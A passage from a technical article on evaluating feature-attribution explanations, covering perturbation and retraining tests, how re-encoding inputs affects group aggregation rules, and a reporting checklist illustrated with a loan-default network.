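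Experiments on images and video show how much such distortions can matter. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) compared removing square patches with removing irregular segments. It split each frame into 256 patches or about 256 segments, so each step removed about the same area on average. It concluded that removing small, scattered regions can make the output collapse even if the regions are unimportant, and it replaced deletion tests with tests that insert regions. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing perturbation tests often distinguish poorly between valid and random attributions.

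*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separates the loss of information from the effect of isolated missing pixels. It selects a set of pixels by their attributions, then removes random pixels from that set. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) limits the distortion by removing at most 15% of the pixels. In the loan network, the same limit would let the analyst remove ten components, enough to remove age and region but not the text.

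Removal of image segments can also be measured by the number of segments or the number of pixels. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) ranks segments of rock-grain images by their mean attribution and removes them in 20 batches with roughly equal numbers of segments. Because segments can differ in area, some batches may remove more pixels than others. Plotting the prediction against the area removed would show whether this affects the result.

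A more direct control is to remove a random set of the same size. *ModHiFi* (2025) did this with components inside an image classifier. Removing about 22% of the components, chosen because it had scored them as important, lowered accuracy by around 70%, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 32%. Almost half of the 70% drop would therefore have occurred without any ranking. For groups of inputs, removing the random set should also move the input about as far as removing the real group does, because removing the same number of components can move the input by different distances.

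Retraining after each removal avoids unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey explain that, in this version of the test, the analyst compares removing the highest-ranked features with removing the same share at random. But *Unifying VXAI* (2025) points out that retraining evaluates how informative the selected features are on average and does not directly assess the explanation of a particular prediction.

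### Changing the encoding without retraining

An analyst can also test an aggregation rule by changing the encoding while keeping every prediction the same. This needs no retraining, because a short function can convert the new columns back into the old ones before they reach the network. The function averages duplicated columns, drops constant ones and reverses rotations. Splitting a group only requires changing the list of groups.

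The table shows what should happen to a group's score when the analyst re-encodes the input and baseline in the same way. The first four rules use integrated gradients, and the last uses baseline Shapley values.

| Change | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Absolute per-component mean | L2 norm | Group as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate every column | Same | Same | Halves | Falls by 29% | Same |
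| Double the size with constants | Same | Same | Halves | Same | Same |
| Rotate the axes | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Split into two groups | Parts add up to the old score | Parts add up to the old score | Size-weighted average of the parts is the old score | Squares of the parts add up to the old square | Parts may not add up to the old score |

These changes can reverse rankings in the original loan network. For the applicant in the earlier example, region has an absolute mean of 0.075 and text has 0.050. Adding five constant columns to region lowers its mean to 0.046, below text. Under the absolute sum, text ranks first with 3.20. If the network is linear, rotating the embedding so that one axis points along the text's displacement reduces that sum to 0.40, below both age and region.

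A single rotation may leave the ranking unchanged by chance, so it is better to try many random rotations and report how often each input ranks first. It is also useful to test realistic alternatives, such as the re-encoded late payments in *Why Groups Matter*. A score can pass these checks without being informative, since a rule that gave every group zero would pass them all.

### What to report

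Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for attribution studies covers much of what a reader needs to judge a size effect. Researchers following it define their features and groups, and state whether they took absolute values, normalised the scores or aggregated them. Other items cover the baseline, the treatment of missing inputs, random seeds, uncertainty, and checks such as training on shuffled targets. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

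When groups differ in length, a report also needs details such as the size of each group and the step at which the analyst takes absolute values. A report on the loan network might contain the following entries.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Estimated probability of default for 10,000 applicants |
| Groups and sizes | Age: 1 number; region: 8 one-hot columns; text: 64 embedding components |
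| Attribution method | Integrated gradients with 200 steps |
| Baseline | 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, with attributions averaged over them |
| Aggregation rule | Sum within each group |
| Sign handling | Absolute value after adding within the group and before averaging over applicants |
| Normalisation | None |
| Repeated training | Average and standard deviation over 20 networks |
| Size check | Percentile against 50 networks trained on shuffled outcomes |
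| Encoding check | How often each input ranks first over 100 random rotations of the text embedding |

The report should give the uncorrected scores next to the percentiles, because the percentiles do not show how much each input contributed. Also publishing each applicant's component attributions would let readers with a different question apply another aggregation rule.
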